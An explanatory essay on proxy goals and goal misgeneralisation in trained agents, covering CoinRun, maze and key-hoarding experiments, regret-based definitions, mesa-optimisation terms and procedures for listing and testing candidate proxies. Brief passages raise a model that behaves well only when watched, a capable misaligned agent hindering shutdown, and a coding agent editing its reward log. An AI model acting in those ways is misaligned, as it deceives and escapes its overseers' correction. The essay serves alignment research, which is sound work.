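# Robust and non-robust proxy goals in trained agents

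## What a proxy goal is and what makes one robust

An agent that learns from reward can end up pursuing a goal its designers never intended if that goal led to much the same behaviour as the intended one during training. Researchers call such a goal a proxy goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

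Reward is the number that a training program gives the agent for what it does, here for touching the coin. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The training distribution is the mix of situations in training, including how often each occurs. For this agent, it was many different levels, all with the coin on the right. A distribution shift is a change in that mix between training and use.

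The target, R, is the goal the designer trains the agent to pursue. A proxy goal, R′, is a different goal, but an agent that pursues it also performs well on the target in the situations it meets in training. The proxy need not resemble the target. For example, "go right" can be a proxy for "collect coins" if going right leads the agent to coins during training.

### Where proxy and target separate

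Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave these ideas a mathematical form. Write V(R, π, s) for the reward that policy π collects on average in situation s when goal R does the scoring. The regret of π is its shortfall from the best result possible in the same situation:

regret of π in s = (maximum over all policies π′ of V(R, π′, s)) − V(R, π, s)

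Consider the policies with zero regret under the proxy in situation s. If all of them also have zero regret under the target, practice in s can never correct an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. If at least one of them has regret above some margin C under the target, s is a separating situation, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "distinguishing". Suppose the coin hangs in the air halfway along the level. One agent that goes right will brush against it and another will jump over it, and both are flawless at going right. The level separates the two goals even if a particular agent happens to touch the coin.

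A proxy goal is robust across a given range of new situations if pursuing it still serves the target throughout that range, and non-robust if it stops doing so somewhere in the range. Calling a proxy robust is meaningless without stating the range. If the target is to reach the coin, "go right" still works with new obstacles, new enemies and longer levels, as long as the coin stays at the end. It fails if the coin is moved. If the coin stays in place but changes colour, "go right" still works, while "reach the yellow thing" fails, even though it sounds much closer to the target. Ranking two proxies by robustness therefore requires first saying which changes are expected.

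How often separating situations occur also affects whether training exposes the proxy. Suppose results range from 0 to 1 and an agent that goes right loses the full 1 in every separating level. If 2 per cent of training levels separate, its average regret in training is 0.02, which a designer could easily attribute to ordinary imperfection. If 90 per cent of levels separate after release, the same policy has an average regret of 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their problem as a rise in the share of separating situations, from α in training to a larger β in use. The worrying case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

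When α is exactly zero, good training results cannot show which goal the agent has. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with the invented word "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and fails afterwards, training an AI on safe responses can equally be described as training it on saferous ones. Learning methods tend to favour simple rules, so they seem unlikely to learn most rules of this sort, which look contrived. But "go right" is also simple, quite possibly simpler than "reach the coin", and a saferous rule would not be contrived if the condition were that somebody is watching. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) raises the possibility of a deceptive model that behaves well only under observation, and adds that a model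 can also go wrong after a shift without deception.

The margin C also needs thought, because regret measures only the distance from the best possible result, and an agent can fall well short of that and still be worth having. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore propose two other reference points. Baseline value is the value, by the designer's preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys an agent. An agent that does worse than this is detrimental, but it may do only minor harm, such as knocking over a vase, so they add a second reference point, orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events that is very simple to describe and unrelated to what the designer wants, such as a world whose state is drawn at random. The further performance falls from baseline towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is, since the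 agent has undone more of what people had built up. By this standard the CoinRun agent is merely suboptimal, because nobody would have fetched the coin without it either.

### Proxies in the reward and proxies in the agent

"Proxy" also commonly refers to something the designer writes down. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) use it for the loss that training minimises, together with the data and a threshold for an acceptable result. Their main example is a driving system that learns by imitating people. Many people roll through stop signs, so the system does this more often as it gets better at imitating them. It can also lower its average loss by predicting more accurately where drivers position themselves on a wide road, while getting worse at rare hazards that barely affect the average. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward (or, here, the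 loss) differs from what the designer wants.

CoinRun's reward was specified correctly. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but it learned to move right instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same game to illustrate that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the goal is specified perfectly. It also notes that both faults can occur together, as when a designer specifies a slightly wrong goal and the agent then learns a different one.

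A later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues gives a fairly simple way to tell the two apart, which is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores well, while one that follows a learned proxy into a situation where the proxy and the reward diverge scores badly. The difference matters for repairs. Rewriting the reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already right and its training lacked levels with the coin somewhere else. The two uses of "proxy" do overlap, however. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of data as part of the designer's proxy, and in that wide sense a set of levels with the coin always on the right is itself a faulty proxy.

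### When skills survive and the goal does not

Agents also fail in new situations because their skills break down, which is called a capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, reports that in the same game, changing the contrast of the image the agent receives is enough to make it play incompetently. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the target.

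*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for using the term. In the new situation, the agent must still be capable of what the target goal requires, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. The paper provisionally counts an agent as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would bring out the skill much faster than learning it from scratch. In the paper's running example, an agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its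 falling reward.

In very small environments, researchers can calculate how likely it is that a policy is goal-directed. The later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues compares how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing a goal with how probable it would be for one that merely reacts by a fixed rule. On a small grid, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 to one that got lost when its starting square changed. Koch and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

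*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes measuring robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the target. People usually treat robustness as one quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working when conditions change, and assume that more is always better. With two axes, more robust capabilities help only insofar as the goal holds up too. For some systems, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

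A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one because it has more optimisation power, meaning that it can move the world further towards the states its goal ranks highest. An incompetent agent has little of this power in the new situation and does damage only by accident. A competent one can steer towards states that are arbitrarily bad for the target, and if it is capable enough it might, as Mikulik notes, hinder attempts to shut it down. The sphere-visiting agent is a small-scale example. It would usually have earned 0 or 1 by doing nothing or moving at random, but it fell well below zero by capably following the wrong guide. In the terms of Marklund and colleagues, this took it from suboptimal to detrimental.

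*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the world responds to its actions and one that judges which outcomes are good. Improving the predictive model should reduce capability failures. But if the model that judges outcomes is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong outcome.

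The possible damage from a wrong goal grows with the agent's ability. This is a claim about worst cases, and it doesn't mean that every wrong goal does more harm than incompetence. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin does no more harm than one that dies at the first obstacle. Koch and colleagues give a self-driving car that fails to brake as their example of mere incompetence, and that failure can kill someone.

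Mikulik admits that neither axis has an obvious measure. William_S, a reader of the note, suggested measuring the capability axis by inferring from the agent's behaviour in new situations which reward it seems to be maximising, training a new system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs to match the agent. More steps would mean the agent had kept more of its skill. This method depends on inferring the reward correctly, which is hard for reasons discussed below.

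### The vocabulary of 2019

Much of the terminology in this field comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They were concerned with trained networks that themselves search over possible plans or outputs, comparing them by an internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the score that training uses. Making the base objective match what the designer wants is the outer alignment problem, and making the mesa-objective match the base objective is the inner alignment problem. A proxy that the designer wrote into the reward is therefore an outer alignment failure, while a proxy that the network learned under a correct reward is an inner one.

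A mesa-optimiser is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. The agent is then tested in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It was robustly aligned if it goes to the blue door, and pseudo-aligned if it goes to the red objects. Robust alignment is more demanding than a robust proxy, which has to hold only across a stated range. An agent that seeks red things is pseudo-aligned, but it will still serve its owner well in a building where all the doors, and nothing else, are red.

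Hubinger and colleagues then distinguish types of pseudo-alignment, using mostly cleaning robots as examples. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy brings about the target. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible leaves them clean, until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. In instrumental alignment, pursuing the target is a means to the proxy. A robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner cleans the floor because that is the easiest source of dust in training, but it stops doing so when it finds a better source, such as the soil in a potted plant. Both are special cases of proxy alignment, in which the agent pursues some factor X because it increases the proxy, and X also increases the target.

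Terminology for proxy goals varies. Koch and colleagues describe an agent that learned to hoard keys when only opening chests earned reward, and they list the keys under "instrumental goals" because keys are a means to chests. In the 2019 scheme, that agent is closer to side-effect alignment, since gathering keys leads to open chests.

Two further categories do not depend on any such causal link. An approximately aligned system has an objective close to the base objective, with some error because the network cannot represent it exactly. A suboptimality-aligned system behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist may clean diligently because it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It will stop when it learns that the dirt still exists. This can happen without any change in its surroundings, so a judge who looks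 only for changes in the environment will miss the risk.

### Whether the agent needs a goal inside it

None of the basic definitions requires an explicit goal or a search process inside the agent. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is for from what it searches for. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in very reliably but optimises nothing. They define an agent's behavioural objective as the goal that best explains what it does, whatever it was trained for. Koch and colleagues attribute a behavioural objective to an agent only where this helps predict its behaviour, and Shah and colleagues ask only that the behaviour fit a goal. "Go right" can therefore be the CoinRun agent's behavioural objective even if no part of the network represents it.

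This notion has a weakness, though. Hubinger and colleagues formally define the behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, which is the reward that the agent's behaviour maximises. If the inference covers every situation and assumes the agent makes no mistakes, it always finds an objective the agent fulfils perfectly, even if that objective is only "do whatever this agent does", so capability failures are impossible by definition. If the inference allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which odd behaviours are mistakes and which reflect unusual preferences. And if it uses only training behaviour, many objectives fit equally well but imply different behaviour in the situations that matter, which are those outside training.

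These difficulties have led some researchers to propose an alternative to the objective-focused approach, which divides the problem into specifying the right goal and making sure the agent has it. Their generalisation-focused approach asks whether the system behaves well in training, and then whether its behaviour stays acceptable everywhere else. It uses goals only as an aid to prediction. On this view, capability failure and goal misgeneralisation are the ends of a spectrum, and an agent that acts from a mix of habits poses no special problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the idea furthest. They express what the designer wants as many separate requirements, withhold some of them from training, and measure whether success on the rest carries over to those withheld.

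In practice, the two framings differ over whether a few goals predict an agent's behaviour better than a plain record of what it has done so far. There is some evidence that they do for small agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, one goal object at a time, and then offered them pairs of objects. Training had not required consistent choices between two objects, but a model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. These are toy mazes, and the result is a graded set of preferences, which is looser than a single clean R′. Still, thinking in terms of goals helps researchers decide what to test in a way that thinking about generalisation alone does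 not, since someone who suspects an agent has learned "go right" would know to move the coin.

A person who has to judge whether a trained agent's goals will hold can proceed as follows:

1. Name the candidate proxies that training could have produced.
2. Test the agent in situations that separate them from the target.
3. Weigh the surviving candidates together, since an agent may have several.
4. Allow for growth in the agent's abilities, which can break a proxy even when the surroundings stay the same.
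5. Retrain where a proxy fails within the expected range, and test again.

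## Listing the proxies that training is likely to produce

A designer can list candidate proxies by starting from the record of the situations the agent met in training, what it did in them and what reward it received. Any goal that would have earned about the same reward is a candidate, and there are usually several. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Which model the designer gets can depend on details that seem not to matter, such as the random seed used to generate a network's starting weights. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained image, language and medical systems and changed only such details, the resulting models performed similarly on ordinary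 tests but differently on tests built to probe particular weaknesses.

The same thing happens with agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, varying only the random seed. They then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Most agents could still navigate, but their preferences differed, with many preferring the line and others the gem.

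A different problem arises when the proxy does better than the target in training. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. Retraining with another random seed would not help, because every well-trained copy would use the ink.

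*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generates candidate proxies by placing possible goals on a diagram of what causes what in training, from the agent's actions to the reward that strengthens some of its tendencies. Candidates include reward itself, things that lead to reward, things that reward leads to, and things that merely share a cause with it. For example, a coding agent might seek a high number in the log file that records its rewards. The number has no effect on training, but if the agent can raise it only by passing tests, which also raises the real reward, training will strengthen this goal. This no longer holds once the agent can edit the file, because it can then raise the number without passing tests.

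An AI can also earn high reward through several narrow goals, each active in only some situations. Each goal has to correlate with reward only where it is active. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when the AI reflects on them.

The resulting list is long, but four considerations help to order it: how closely a proxy tracks reward, how often pursuing it leads to reward, how easily the agent perceives the features the proxy depends on, and what the agent learned earlier.

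### How closely a proxy tracks reward

Training discourages a proxy if pursuing it reduces the agent's reward, but this effect can be surprisingly weak. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region in each run. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

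Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a possible explanation. They analyse an idealised learner that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity. Leaving out smaller terms and a scaling constant, this learner favours the policies with the lowest value of

n × G + λ × log n

Here n is the number of episodes of experience, G is the policy's average regret, and λ measures the policy's complexity. A policy has a high λ if few settings of the network's weights come close to producing it.

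In a hypothetical example, "go to the corner" has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 2, while "go to the cheese" has no regret and a λ of 10. The learner favours the corner for about the first 500 episodes. If separating situations were a hundred times rarer, the corner policy's regret would be 0.001, and the learner would favour it for about 91,000 episodes.

Elliott and colleagues checked the predicted pattern in a small grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese where it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each change while the estimated complexity rose. Stopping training in the middle phase would have produced a fairly competent agent that pursued a location. The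 theory assumes an idealised learner and the experiment used one tiny world, so neither shows how long a proxy would last in a large system. They do give a reason to take simple, slightly wrong proxies seriously even after long training.

### How often a proxy pays out

An agent can learn from reward only when it receives some, so if it rarely reaches the target, an intermediate step that comes up often gives it much more to learn from, as with the agent that hoarded keys. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent with limited experience or computation can score higher on the true reward if it trains on a different one. Designers usually treat the fitness used to judge an agent's whole life and the reward it learns from as the same thing. Singh and colleagues separated the two, then searched through many possible rewards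 for the one whose agents achieved the highest fitness.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

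The bird plans using a model of the world that it learns from experience. The model uses only the bird's current observation, so it keeps no record of which corridors are empty. When the reward is 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, the model predicts food where the bird has eaten before. No worm will return to that spot until the bird has eaten one somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck. It ate 1.09 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5.

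Singh and colleagues then allowed rewards of the form

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing from the second term, repeating it after two steps earns half of b, and repeating it after a hundred earns nearly all of b. The best weights they found were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989. By its own reward, this bird values a long-neglected move almost seven times as much as a worm, and yet it ate 408.7 worms on average, because the search for neglected moves takes it round all the corridors. The small weight on eating is still necessary. Without it, the bird would leave worms uneaten except by accident.

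The proxy makes up for something the bird cannot do. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared the bird rewarded for neglected moves with an agent in the same corridors that kept track of where it had already searched. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step in the long run, against the bird's 0.075. In a second version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A different reward helped at intermediate planning depths, but not at eight steps or more, which is enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

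Singh and colleagues also tried a world in which the boxes that would later hold food stayed empty for the first half of an agent's life. The best reward penalised hunger less just after a box opened (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents therefore practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and already knew how when the food came. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

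In these experiments, an outer search selected the reward, much as evolution may have selected animals' intermediate drives. The experiments explain why such a search would select a proxy. They are weaker evidence about an agent trained on the true reward throughout, since none of them shows such an agent coming to treat a useful step as a goal. Still, useful steps that come up often belong on the list, particularly if the target is rare and the agent cannot plan far enough ahead to reach it directly.

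### What the agent can easily perceive

Image classifiers often rely on a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but doesn't define it, such as the background behind an animal. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

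Hermann and colleagues built artificial tasks with two features, one of which indicated the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The other, the shortcut, was less reliable but amplified so that it stood out more in the input. When the shortcut was 85 per cent reliable and amplified 64 times as much as the other feature, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and this excess was greater in deeper networks. The effect also appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A standard image network relied too much on the circle when it was the larger shape, even if the square was the better guide. Hermann and colleagues also prove that, among simplified two-layer networks, a purely linear network has no such bias but one with a common type of nonlinear unit does.

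Predictivity and availability are related. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the right answer rose. In the same paper, a network trained on bird pictures with two shortcuts learned one faster than the right answer and the other more slowly in the early phase, so looking for proxies by early learning speed would have missed the slower one.

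Agents and people can also find different things easy to perceive. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that the agents using mainly the green grid went for the green line, and that those using the red grid went for the yellow gem. On this account, colour drives both choices, even though the agents that chose the line seem to a person to care about shape.

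The account is incomplete, because on plain black backgrounds, agents' preference for green lines over red ones explained only 56 per cent of the variation in their preference for a yellow gem over a red line. Some results were also odd in ways that no general rule would have predicted. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

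### Coloured shapes and earlier goals

Brown and Young's maze experiments give the fullest evidence on how perception and earlier learning combine. Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which every cell has a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as an image, earns 1 for reaching the goal object, loses 0.1 on each step that doesn't reach it, and has up to 200 steps per attempt. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring) make 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal, adding 96 agents for a total of 108.

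For the tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent met each pair in 100 mazes, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either. They then fitted a score to every object so that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores like these cannot describe an agent that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. They predicted about 90 per cent of those remaining pairs correctly, averaged over an enlarged set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. That figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

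Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Early goals persisted in an agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, even though neither was rewarded in the second stage.

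When the two goals shared a feature, the old goal also interfered with learning the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It already went towards red things, so it learned little about the shape. For some such pairs, performance did not drop when the goal changed. Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

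### Predicting preferences from the training history

The scores describe an agent after someone has tested it. Brown and Young also wanted to predict its choices from its training history alone, and for this they developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers and simulates training on those. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for every colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it does not.
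2. Give the simulated agent ten weights, w, and calculate an object's value as v = φ · Sw. The table S, called the saliency matrix, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others.
3. Turn the goal's value into the chance that the agent reaches it: p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Change w in small steps that increase J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The first term grows with success. The second is largest at p = 1/2 and keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain, with τ setting its strength.
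5. If there is a second stage of training, start it from the weights that the first stage left.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of real agents, and adjust S, τ and the common starting weight to reduce the error. The same 57 numbers serve all 298 agents.

When a maze contains a distracting object, the formula for p also includes that object's value. When there is no distracting object, the changes in the fourth step stop when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81 per cent chance of reaching the goal. Each of the goal's features gets a share of the increase proportional to its salience.

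We can calculate the final values for the agent that trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore spillover and start every value at zero. The fitted saliences (the diagonal entries of S multiplied by its own transpose) are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. In the first stage, the red diamond's value has to rise from 0 to 1.43. Red receives 4.5/8.0 of this, or 0.80, and diamond receives 0.63. At the start of the second stage, the red cross is already worth 0.80 because it is red, so its value has to rise by only another 0.63. Red receives 4.5/13.4 of that and ends at 1.01, and cross receives the remaining 0.42. Diamond stays at 0.63 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

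| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Even this simplified version reproduces the old goal's persistence and the new goal's weakness. It also predicts that the agent trained on the red cross last would choose a diamond over a cross of the same colour.

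The full method correctly identified the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77 and 72 per cent on the same two measures. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, so order explains little of the overall variation, though it matters a lot for some agents. These figures come from a fit to all the data, but the error was only slightly larger on training histories that Brown and Young held out.

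It's hard to say how much of this applies to other systems, because Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages. They also trained each agent with a single seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that individual agents could well have turned out differently with another seed, so the averages are more reliable than any single case. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which would be false for a goal such as "red things unless they are crosses".

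The dominance of shape probably transfers least. Brown and Young attribute it to their type of network, and Langosco and colleagues' maze agents favored color over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line after training on a yellow line. There is better evidence that persistence and inhibition are general. Other researchers have found that networks lose some of their capacity to learn new things as training continues, and that dominant features can suppress the learning of others. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone. However, Brown and Young cite other work suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and early goals.

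### A candidate list for a maze agent

A convenient worked example is the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agent started from random weights, takes a small image of the maze as input and has no memory of earlier steps. It was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, which also ended the level. The table ranks six goals it might have learned. The ranking is a judgement, since no formula combines the four considerations.

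| Rank and candidate | Tracks reward | Pays out | Ease of perception | Earlier learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the upper right corner | Perfectly | In every completed level | High: same place in every maze | Builds on a habit of heading up and right |
| 2. Reach something yellow | Perfectly, if nothing else is yellow | In every completed level | Fairly high: one colour grid may be enough | None |
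| 3. Reach the cheese (the target) | Perfectly | In every completed level | Lower: a small shape in a coarse picture | None |
| 4. Head up and right | Loosely: walls force detours | Often, in part | Very high | Probably appears first |
| 5. End the level | Perfectly | In every completed level | Low: no visible sign in advance | None |
| 6. Go where it has not been lately | Loosely | On most steps | None: it needs a memory | None |

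Four of the six candidates track reward perfectly, so that criterion does little to separate them. The ranking depends mostly on what the agent can perceive and which simple policies it is likely to learn first. "Head up and right" would rank higher for an agent that had trained only briefly, but it leads into dead ends, and further training should replace it with something that can handle walls. The goal that worked so well for Singh and colleagues' bird comes last because this agent can't remember where it has been, but it would rank higher for an agent with a memory. Earlier training would also change the order. If the network had first learned to collect yellow objects in another game, "reach something yellow" might well rank first. Pretraining raises the same issue for language models.

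*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that once the cheese could be anywhere, this agent ignored it and went to the corner in some mazes, but went to the cheese in others. The corner was therefore a real proxy, but not the agent's only goal. The visits to the cheese fit both "reach the cheese" and "reach something yellow", and distinguishing the two would require a maze containing a yellow object of another shape.

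## Testing an agent where proxy and target come apart

A list of candidates narrows down what training could have produced. To find out what it did produce, a tester has to put the agent in situations where the candidates lead to different behaviour. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the suspected proxy precisely enough to predict what the agent will do. "Go right" predicts that the agent will run past a coin halfway along the level.
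2. Build situations that separate the proxy from the target, and change as little else as possible.
3. Check that the agent's skills survive in these situations, because an agent that gets stuck reveals little about its goal.
4. Measure how well the agent does by the target and how well it does by the proxy.
5. Think of a rival proxy that would explain the same results, and build a situation in which it predicts something different.

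Finding a situation that separates two goals can take some working out. In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from two choices that a user, Alice, made in the past. Alice first took a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7, turning down a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. Later, Alice took a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop daytime flight at 7. The assistant scores flights by the formula

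score = a × cost + b × stops + c × (1 if at night, otherwise 0)

and looks for weights that put Alice's choices on top. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, since Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit both choices equally well, and they describe somebody who likes expensive night flights. Alice's pick was the only non-stop flight each time, so a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain it. To separate the two sets of weights, offer the assistant a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop.

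Testers can't read a trained network's goal from a few weights, so they usually have to infer it from behaviour. But an agent that does badly when the proxy and target differ may have lost its skills rather than be pursuing the proxy. In later work on rare situations of this kind, Abdel Sadek and colleagues guarded against this confusion by checking their agents on ordinary levels, then scoring them by the proxy on levels where the two goals differ.

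### The coin, the corner, the gem and the keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the founding experiments on modified versions of games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels automatically. Their agents saw only the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. With so many levels, an agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves, so it had to learn skills that might still work after the game changed.

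In the coin game, the only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. For the test described earlier, the researchers put the coin at a random place the agent could reach, and the agent generally ran past it.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agent got the visible coin more often than that, so it was not completely indifferent to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that had a memory and learned by a different algorithm. Averaged over ten training runs, those agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

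Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels, with the coin placed at random in some of them. Placing it at random in just 2 per cent of levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) made the agent much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by training agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Those agents could then collect coins anywhere in the level.

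There is no general figure for how much variety is enough, though. The maze agents described earlier kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. A tester should therefore look at the training levels themselves, because a few unreported coins in unusual places could change which goal the agent learns.

Moving the cheese exposed the maze agent's preference for the corner, just as moving the coin had exposed "go right". In another maze experiment, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line whose position varied, so location could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the agent clearly preferred the gem.

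Whether the preference counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The training reward fits "collect yellow things" as well as it fits "collect lines", and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only if they assume the agent was meant to collect lines. A single pair of objects also can't show whether the agent likes yellow, likes gems or avoids red. Testing many pairs, as Brown and Young did, can separate these explanations. For example, a yellow gem and a red gem differ only in colour.

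In the fourth game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, such as 5 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, such as 10 keys and 5 chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest.

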